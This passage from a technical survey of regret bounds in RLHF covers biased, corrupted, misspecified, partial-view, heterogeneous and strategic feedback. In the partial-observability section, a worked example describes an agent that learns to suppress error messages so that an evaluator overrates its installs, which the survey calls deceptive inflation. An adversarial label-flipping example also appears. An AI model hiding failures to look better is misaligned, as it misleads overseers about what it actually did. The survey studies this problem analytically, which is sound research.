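| As defined | 1 and 2 | 0.55 and 0.55 | The loss never goes away |
| As the proof requires | 1 and 2 | 0.55 and 0.45 | The labels are noisy but right on average in both worlds |
| Only the bias changes | 1 and 1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | One policy is best in both worlds, so g = 0 |

The first version gives a much stronger result than the theorem. If the worlds swap the rewards of two actions, any policy's losses in the two worlds add up to g. The learner therefore loses at least g/2 in one of them, as with the red and blue doors, however many labels it collects. The stated bound of (g/4) · exp(−nακ) is still true, but it shrinks toward zero as n grows, so it doesn't show that the loss persists.

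In the second version, the formula describes how quickly a learner can resolve ordinary noise. It doesn't show that biased feedback causes any regret, because majority voting finds the better action in both worlds.

Gaikwad also claims that learning becomes possible with a calibration oracle, a device that tells the learner which prompts are hard. The learner draws prompts until it has seen enough hard ones, collects a label on each of those and takes a majority vote. To reduce the gap to η, the paper says, it needs at most

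log(g/η) / (2αε²)

prompts. With η = 0.01g and the same α and ε, that is about 92,000 prompts, of which about 920 are hard.

This works in the second version of the problem. In the first, the vote has the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of prompts can bring the loss below g/2 in both. A learner that knows a prompt is hard knows that the labels may be misleading, but not whether they are.

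In the first version, the learner lacks evidence about the direction of the bias. Gaikwad suggests checking labels against separately adjudicated comparisons only to estimate ε, but these comparisons could also supply the missing evidence if the adjudicators are reliable. If experts judge hard prompts correctly 90 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority of five judgments identifies the right world more than 99 percent of the time. Five are enough because the example has only two worlds. If the direction of the bias could change from topic to topic, the learner would need expert judgments on every topic.

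### Whether the learner needs the oracle

Even in the version where the oracle works, the paper doesn't show that the learner needs it. The hard prompts are the same in both worlds. The lower bound applies to every learner, including one that knows from the start which prompts are hard, so it can't show that learners without this knowledge do worse.

The lower bound also depends on what n counts. The paper calls n a budget of queries, but the proof assumes that at most nα labels on average come from hard prompts. This is true if n counts every prompt drawn, labeled or not. If n counted only labels, a learner that could identify the hard prompts could use all 50,000 labels on them instead of about 500, and its loss would fall far below the claimed lower bound.

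When n is the number of prompts, the oracle reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of prompts. A learner that recognises hard prompts labels about 920 out of 92,000 prompts. In this two-world problem, a learner can do the same without an oracle, because the problem description already identifies the hard prompts.

According to a further theorem, a perfect oracle is minimal among those that flag prompts as hard or not. The theorem covers only learners that keep the flagged prompts and take a majority vote, and its measure is the number of prompts they must draw to see enough hard ones. This number depends on the share of hard prompts the oracle flags, but not on how many easy ones it flags by mistake, so an oracle that flags everything would score as well as a perfect one. The proof also contains the false claim that the share of flagged prompts that are hard can't exceed the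 share of hard prompts that get flagged. An oracle that flags half the hard prompts and no easy ones is a counterexample, because the first share is 100 percent and the second is 50 percent.

A proof that the oracle is needed would have to include worlds with different sets of hard prompts. The oracle may help, since a learner that counts the labels on all prompts equally would need about 9.2 million prompts instead of 92,000, as 99 percent of the labels it counts are coin flips. But a better learner might find the hard prompts without the oracle by checking where labels lean consistently to one side.

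Gaikwad describes simulations to test the theory but reports no results, and the figures are placeholders.

### Corrupted labels in a fixed dataset

Some labels are wrong because an annotator pressed the wrong button or somebody tampered with the data. Random errors are the easier case. If 10 percent of labels flip at random, an answer that should win 73 percent of comparisons wins 68 percent, and the estimated difference in reward falls from about 1 to 0.77. A true difference of 4 falls to 2.05. The answers keep their order, but the learned rewards are on the wrong scale, which changes how far a KL-penalised policy moves from the reference. A learner that knows the flip rate f can correct this by replacing each observed win rate p with (p − f)/(1 − 2f).

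*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind worked best on a widely used dialogue dataset from Anthropic when they assumed a flip rate of 10 percent. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the dataset contains such errors.

An adversary who chooses which labels to change can do more damage. Suppose two answers differ in reward by 1, so the better one wins 73 percent of comparisons, and comparisons of this pair make up 4 percent of the data. An adversary who can change 1 percent of all labels can change a quarter of the labels for this pair. Flipping 23 out of every 100 makes the two answers look equally good, whichever is actually better. The learner then loses at least 0.5 on that prompt in one of the two possible cases, however large the dataset is. If the whole dataset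 consisted of comparisons of this pair, the same adversary could only reduce the better answer's win rate from 73 percent to 72.

Coverage therefore matters even more with corrupted data than with clean data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) studies datasets in which an adversary may flip the labels or alter the recorded episodes in a fixed fraction of the comparisons. Its method fits a reward model with a confidence set that allows for the corruption, then chooses a pessimistic policy over that set. Different versions of the method have guarantees under different coverage assumptions.

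In the example with two answers, the corruption has to stay small relative to the number of comparisons of that rare pair. Collecting many more comparisons of the pair achieves this, but collecting more data with the same mixture doesn't if the adversary's share stays at 1 percent.

### When the model can't represent the reward

A learner can also have lasting regret when every annotator is unbiased. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and compare each pair equally often, but the reward model can only score an answer as a constant times its length. If the lengths are 0, 1 and 2, the constant that best predicts the labels is about 0.24, so the learned rewards are 0, 0.24 and 0.48. A learner that maximises them gives the long answer, whose true reward is 0.5 lower than the medium answer's.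 More comparisons don't reduce this loss, because the best constant stays the same.

This is misspecification, which means that the model can't represent the truth for any values of its parameters. Ye and colleagues distinguish a reward model that is too simple, as here, from a wrong preference model, in which the link function is wrong or choices don't depend on a difference in rewards at all. They divide the expected suboptimality gap after n comparisons into three parts:

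E[gap] = gap of the best-fitting model + a variance term + smaller terms

The first part is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, which is 0.5 in the length example. The variance term comes from random error in the parameters and shrinks like 1/n.

Ye and colleagues propose a method that reduces the variance term. Developers usually know the reference policy, so they can sample any number of unlabelled pairs of answers from it. A second, more flexible preference model predicts the labels for these pairs. The method adds the loss computed from those predictions and subtracts the same quantity for the labelled pairs. The two corrections cancel on average but reduce the noise.

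This method does not change the first part of the gap. Lower variance reduces the second part only if the true value is concave in the parameters near the best-fitting model. This condition needs checking when the model is misspecified, because the parameters that best predict the labels may not give the best policy.

In a test on film reviews, with a known true reward whose maximum was 1, the method reached a reward of about 0.95 when the second model and the reference policy were both correct. When both were wrong, the reward stayed below 0.8. On the Anthropic data, a GPT model judged the method's answers better than those of direct preference optimisation in 78 to 81 percent of comparisons. This suggests an improvement over that method, but it doesn't measure the distance to the best possible policy.

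Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound the cost of misspecification for a learner that keeps exploring. They assume that some function in the learner's class is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and answer. The learner observes noisy rewards, not comparisons, and adds ζ to its exploration bonus. Its regret in the KL-penalised objective is then at most of order

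η · (d · log(NT/δ) + Tζ²)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of functions in the class and d measures its complexity. With ζ = 0, this is the logarithmic bound of Zhao and colleagues. Otherwise, the second term grows linearly with T. For η = 5 and ζ = 0.05, it is 0.0125 per round, or 12,500 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

Because ζ is squared, small errors add little to the bound under a strong penalty. Large errors or a weak penalty soon make the bound useless. In the length example, even a model that can also add a constant to every reward is off by at least 0.375 for some answer. The second term is then 0.14 per round for η = 1, but 1.4 for η = 10, which exceeds the range of rewards. For problems with H steps, the term becomes ηH³Tζ². With H = 10, η = 5 and ζ = 0.05, that is 12.5 per episode, which exceeds the maximum reward of 10.

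The condition on ζ applies to every possible answer, so a large error on a rare answer counts as much as the same error on a common one. The main theorems also assume the learner knows ζ. If it doesn't, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several guesses of ζ and using a standard procedure to choose among them.

They prove no lower bound, so a better algorithm might avoid part of the linear term. A richer class of reward functions can reduce ζ, but it usually has a larger d and N, so the learner needs more data to find the right function.

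## When human feedback does not determine one reward

Even with unlimited labels from unbiased annotators, several reward functions may fit the labels equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, two actions may have rewards of 1 and 0 under one function, and 6 and 5 under another. The first action is better under both, so a learner that optimises the wrong one has no regret.

But if the second candidate gives rewards of 0 and 1, the learner can't tell which action is better. As with the red and blue doors, its expected loss is at least 0.5 under one of the two candidates.

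In problems with several steps, quite different reward functions can be equivalent. In the three-state example, we could add 0.3 to the reward for reaching high and subtract 0.3 from the reward for both actions there. Every episode would have the same total reward, so every policy would keep its value. Such changes, known as potential shaping, alter the total by at most a constant.

Comparisons of whole episodes determine the optimal policy if annotators see everything that happens, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and all the labels reflect a single reward function. Skalse and colleagues showed that the win probabilities then fix the total reward of every possible episode, up to a constant (restated in Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *When Your AIs Deceive You*). If any of these conditions fails, the comparisons may not determine which policy is optimal, and regret is then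 undefined until we decide which policy to treat as optimal.

### Unknown irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption about how rewards produce choices. They give the learner a person's full policy, which specifies what the person would do in every state. The learner's goal is to find the policy that is optimal for the person's actual reward, which may differ from the person's own policy. To find that reward, the learner also needs the person's planner, the function that turns a reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases.

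Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and always choose the worse option, or have no preference and act from habit. Observing more of these choices doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choices. Every reward function fits every policy, since we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

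Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. They take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. A short proof uses the fact that R and −R both fit the person's behaviour. The regrets of a policy π under the two add up to

[max J_R − J_R(π)] + [J_R(π) − min J_R] = max J_R − min J_R

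so one of them is at least half the difference between the best and worst policies. In the three-state example that difference is 0.52. Every policy therefore loses at least 0.26 under either the true reward or its negative.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given the person's policy, a few more lines of code produce a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs that policy, together with a reward of zero everywhere. Every correct explanation must reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than this one. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

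A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that a realistic explanation is longer is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language.

The theorem rules out learning without assumptions, but fairly weak assumptions remove much of the ambiguity. If people choose the better of two options more often than not, the tea drinker must prefer tea. With three or more outcomes, this assumption gives only the order of preference, which isn't enough when actions have uncertain results. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model with one unknown noise level, their choices determine rewards up to a shift and a common scale, neither of which affects which action is best.

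Armstrong and Mindermann also expect such assumptions to help. They note that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is irrational, so people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. But behaviour can't fully confirm these assumptions. Human biases are systematic, so a learner that treats all mistakes as random noise may interpret a repeated mistake as a preference.

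### Evaluators who see only part of an episode

Lang and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model but let the evaluator see only part of what happens, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and compares expected total rewards under that belief. There is one evaluator with one reward function, and the optimal policy maximises the reward for what actually happens.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented rewards, an agent tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. It can run the installer normally or suppress error messages. An evaluator who sees an empty log believes there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it never tried.

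| Outcome | True reward | Log | Apparent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, with or without suppression | 2 | Success message | 2 |
| Failure, errors shown | −1 | Error message | −1 |
| Failure, errors suppressed | −2 | Empty | −0.2 |
| No attempt | 0 | Empty | −0.2 |

Running the installer normally has a true value of 0.5 and appears to be worth 0.5. Suppressing errors has a true value of 0 but appears to be worth 0.9. Standard RLHF learns the apparent rewards, so it trains the agent to suppress errors, which gives a regret of 0.5. If the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more likely than not, running the installer normally would look better than suppressing errors.

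Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for when a learned policy looks better than an optimal policy and makes the evaluator overestimate its reward more. They call the opposite problem overjustification, where the agent gives up true reward to avoid being underestimated. Suppose an installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and the evaluator believes an empty log means success only 20 percent of the time. A silent success worth 2 then appears worth 0.4. The agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, even if this reduces the true reward to 1.5.

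Let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates the reward of policy π. Its apparent value is J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π). The learned policy π̂ has the highest apparent value, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [E⁺(π̂) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π̂)]

If the regret on the left is positive, at least one bracket must be positive. The first bracket corresponds to deceptive inflation and the second to overjustification. Assuming that each state always produces the same observation, Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two occurs whenever the learned policy isn't truly optimal and the optimal policy doesn't have the highest apparent value. In the installer example, the brackets are 0.9 and 0.

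A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can take them into account, but the feedback may still not determine the reward. For example, a success message looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, a true reward of 2 in each case produces the same labels as 12 for success with suppression and −8 for success without it, because the average is 2 either way. More labels cannot distinguish these two possibilities, and a learner that settles on the second will suppress errors.

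In general, feedback cannot distinguish two ways of assigning total rewards to episodes if their difference has the same average under every belief the evaluator may form. The totals must also be sums of rewards for individual states, and this restriction sometimes removes the ambiguity completely, as in Lang and colleagues' example of overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

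Lang and colleagues also tested the approach with simulated evaluators. In three of four cases where standard RLHF failed, a learner that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found the optimal policy. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. Real evaluators don't form beliefs about every state of a computer, so they suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the features they care about, or letting evaluators question the agent.

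### Comparisons that reflect regret

Annotators in robotics and games often compare short segments of an episode. Researchers usually model them as adding up the rewards within each segment. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies annotators who instead judge how far each action falls short of the best one.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. One two-step segment moves toward the goal and another moves away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that an annotator prefers each half the time. But the first segment has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to return to where it started. An annotator who judges by regret prefers the first segment 98 percent of the time.

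An action's regret is −A*, where A* is the advantage function of an optimal policy. The regret model replaces each segment's total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the sum of A* over the segment. If annotators judge by regret, the standard fitting procedure therefore approximates A*, although developers treat the result as a reward function. The benchmark is still the optimal policy for the hidden reward from which A* is derived.

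Treating advantages as rewards is harmless if the fit is exact. The largest advantage in every state is zero, so no policy can have a total above zero, and a policy reaches zero only by acting optimally. In the three-state example, the fitted scores at start are −0.14 for left and 0 for right, so the learner correctly goes right. Treating rewards as advantages can lower return. If annotators judge single steps by immediate reward, a learner that makes this mistake goes left for the immediate reward of 0.5 and loses 0.14 per episode.

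In practice the fit isn't exact. Comparing segments of equal length also leaves the same unknown constant added to every step's score, which matters when episodes can vary in length. An agent that treats the scores as rewards may prolong an episode forever to collect more of them if the constant is positive, or end it too soon if the constant is negative.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid environments, using artificial labels generated by the regret model. They compared an agent that maximises the total of the fitted scores with one that takes the action with the highest score. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which agent would do better from whether any loop had a positive total score and whether the optimal policy ended the episode. Adding segments that continue past the end of an episode with zero reward reduced the problem but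 didn't eliminate it.

These experiments show what happens if annotators judge by regret, but they don't test whether they do. For evidence that they do, Knox and colleagues rely on their 2022 study, in which the regret model predicted human choices better than the usual model.

The regret model also changes how we interpret RLHF for chatbots, though the program stays the same. Developers usually treat each answer as a separate decision, even though it affects the rest of the conversation. If annotators judge by regret, an answer's score already includes those later effects, so choosing the answer with the highest score is correct.

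Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a different comparison. Their annotator compares the value of acting optimally with the value of taking a given step and then continuing as the policy that produced the text would:

regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a)

where μ is that policy. The difference can reverse a preference. Let μ be the coin-flipping policy in the three-state example, and ignore the KL penalty. Going left from start then has a regret of 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24, and going right has a regret of 0.84 − 0.58 = 0.26, so the annotator slightly favours left. In Knox and colleagues' model, the regrets are 0.14 and 0, so the annotator favours right. A learner has to know which comparison annotators are making, even if their reward function is the same.

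Kim and colleagues report consistent improvements on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. These improvements support their method but are only indirect evidence about how annotators think.

### People who want different things

When people disagree, there may be no policy that is best for everyone. Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of users and group B the rest, and a prompt has three possible answers. Answer 1 is worth 1 to group A and 0 to group B, answer 2 is the reverse, and answer 3 is worth 0.7 to both. The table shows how the regret of always giving answer 1 depends on the benchmark.

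| What the optimal policy maximises | Optimal policy | Regret of always giving answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Answer 1 | 0 |
| Utility of the worse-off group | Answer 3 | 0.7 |
| Each group's own utility | Answer 1 for A, answer 2 for B | 0 for A, 1 for B |

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the last benchmark to compare a policy trained on a single reward with the policy that would be optimal for one group under the same KL penalty. Fitting a single reward averages the groups' choices in proportion to their share of the labels. The paper's impossibility result is a lower bound on a group's loss under the single-reward policy. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the labels falls.

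This doesn't show that another way of training a single policy would do better by the same benchmark. In the table, always giving answer 3 still leaves each group 0.3 below its own optimum. The loss would disappear only if the policy could give different answers to different groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore propose the second benchmark, a max-min objective. Their algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that annotator's choices. It then refits each model to its own annotators and repeats both steps. Finally, it trains one policy, at each step improving the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

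The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of annotators. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70 percent of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing. In another test on the same pair of groups, the max-min policy beat the original model 57.5 percent of the time by the first group's standards and 60 percent by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward from the ten-to-one data beat it 55 and 45 percent of the time, respectively. The evaluation used only 50 prompts.

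Max-min training does not weight groups by size. If group B in the example were 1 percent of users, the max-min policy would still give answer 3, with an average utility of 0.7, even though answer 1 would average 0.99.

### Losing average utility to comparisons

Average utility is a simpler benchmark, but comparisons may not reveal which policy maximises it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. A user chooses answer x over answer y with probability σ(b · [u(x) − u(y)]), where σ is the logistic function and b measures how reliably users choose the answer they like better. The optimal policy has the highest average utility among those within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the optimal policy's average utility to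 the learned policy's, with unlimited data.

For example, suppose b = 5 and about 20 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, while the majority only slightly favours the alternatives, so the group sizes can be set so that every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. If each user labels just one pair, the data do not reveal which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. With 100 possible answers, a learner can do little better than pick at random, so it gets about 0.08, a distortion of about 2.4.

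Making the majority's utilities even smaller pushes the ratio toward its limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

This is 1.08 for b = 1, 2.53 for b = 5 and 5.0 for b = 10. The loss arises because the logistic function is curved. If win probabilities were linear in utility differences, average utilities could be recovered from average win rates.

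Higher distortion can come with lower regret. In the example with 100 answers, the regret is about 0.12. If the majority values the ordinary answers at 0.4 instead of 0.1, and we adjust the group sizes to keep all comparisons even, the distortion falls to about 1.9 but the regret rises to 0.21.

When each user labels several pairs, a learner may be able to find the special answer from patterns within one user's labels. The lower bound then applies only to methods, such as RLHF, that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other answer.

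Nash learning from human feedback reaches the bound. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. To see why this works, let L = 1/4, the slope of the logistic function at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(b) − ½)/b, its average slope between 0 and b. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(b(u − v)) − ½ ≤ b(Lu − ℓv)

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the optimal policy, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. This means that L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the optimal policy's, so the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound.

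Without a KL constraint, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about b for large b, twice the best possible. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially in b. Gölz and colleagues show this exponential growth with an example in which annotators mostly compare two answers with a third that the reference policy almost never gives. The fitted reward is accurate for these frequent comparisons but puts the first two answers in the wrong order, and the constraint forces the policy to choose between them. It's unknown whether exponential distortion can occur when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself.

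A policy that uses information about its users can do better than any policy that treats everyone alike. If half of users value only answer 1 and half value only answer 2, no fixed policy can earn an average reward above 0.5. A policy that gives each group the answer it values can earn 1, so its regret against the best fixed policy is −0.5.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies this idea to groups that may overlap. Each group's benchmark is the fixed policy with the highest average utility for that group. The paper's algorithm achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once, and the data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. The bound can't be improved if group membership is unrelated to preferences, but distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer that the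 KL constraint allows. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08 with this algorithm and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

### Annotators who misreport

Annotators who know that their labels affect the policy may exaggerate. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that k annotators have different reward functions and that the optimal policy maximises the average of their values.

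Suppose one annotator prefers answer 1 by a reward difference of 1, and four others prefer answer 2 by 0.5. On average, answer 2 is better by 0.2. If the first annotator answers as if the difference were 3, choosing answer 1 in 95 percent of comparisons instead of 73 percent, the learned average reward favours answer 1 by 0.2. The learner then picks answer 1, which lowers the true average reward by 0.2 and raises the first annotator's reward by 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make one existing method learn an almost arbitrarily bad policy.

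A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two answers.

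Following one annotator can give a much lower average value than a compromise. In one example, each of five annotators has a favourite answer, worth 1 to that annotator and nothing to the others, while a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. Any one annotator's favourite has an average value of 0.2, which is 0.79 less than the compromise. Picking the annotator at random doesn't help, because every favourite has the same average value.

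Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that rewards are linear in d features and that a policy can set the average value of each feature independently within some range. This excludes the example with five favourites, where making one answer more likely makes others less likely. Their algorithm estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median for each feature and chooses a pessimistic policy. In the example with two answers, the median preference is 0.5 in favour of answer 2, and the first annotator doesn't change it by exaggerating.

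Because the estimates are noisy, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks like √(d/n) when each annotator labels n pairs. The policy's loss is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where the second term also depends on coverage. With 10 features and 100 annotators, the first term is about 0.32. Ignoring constants and coverage, each annotator would have to label about a million pairs to bring the second term down to the same size.
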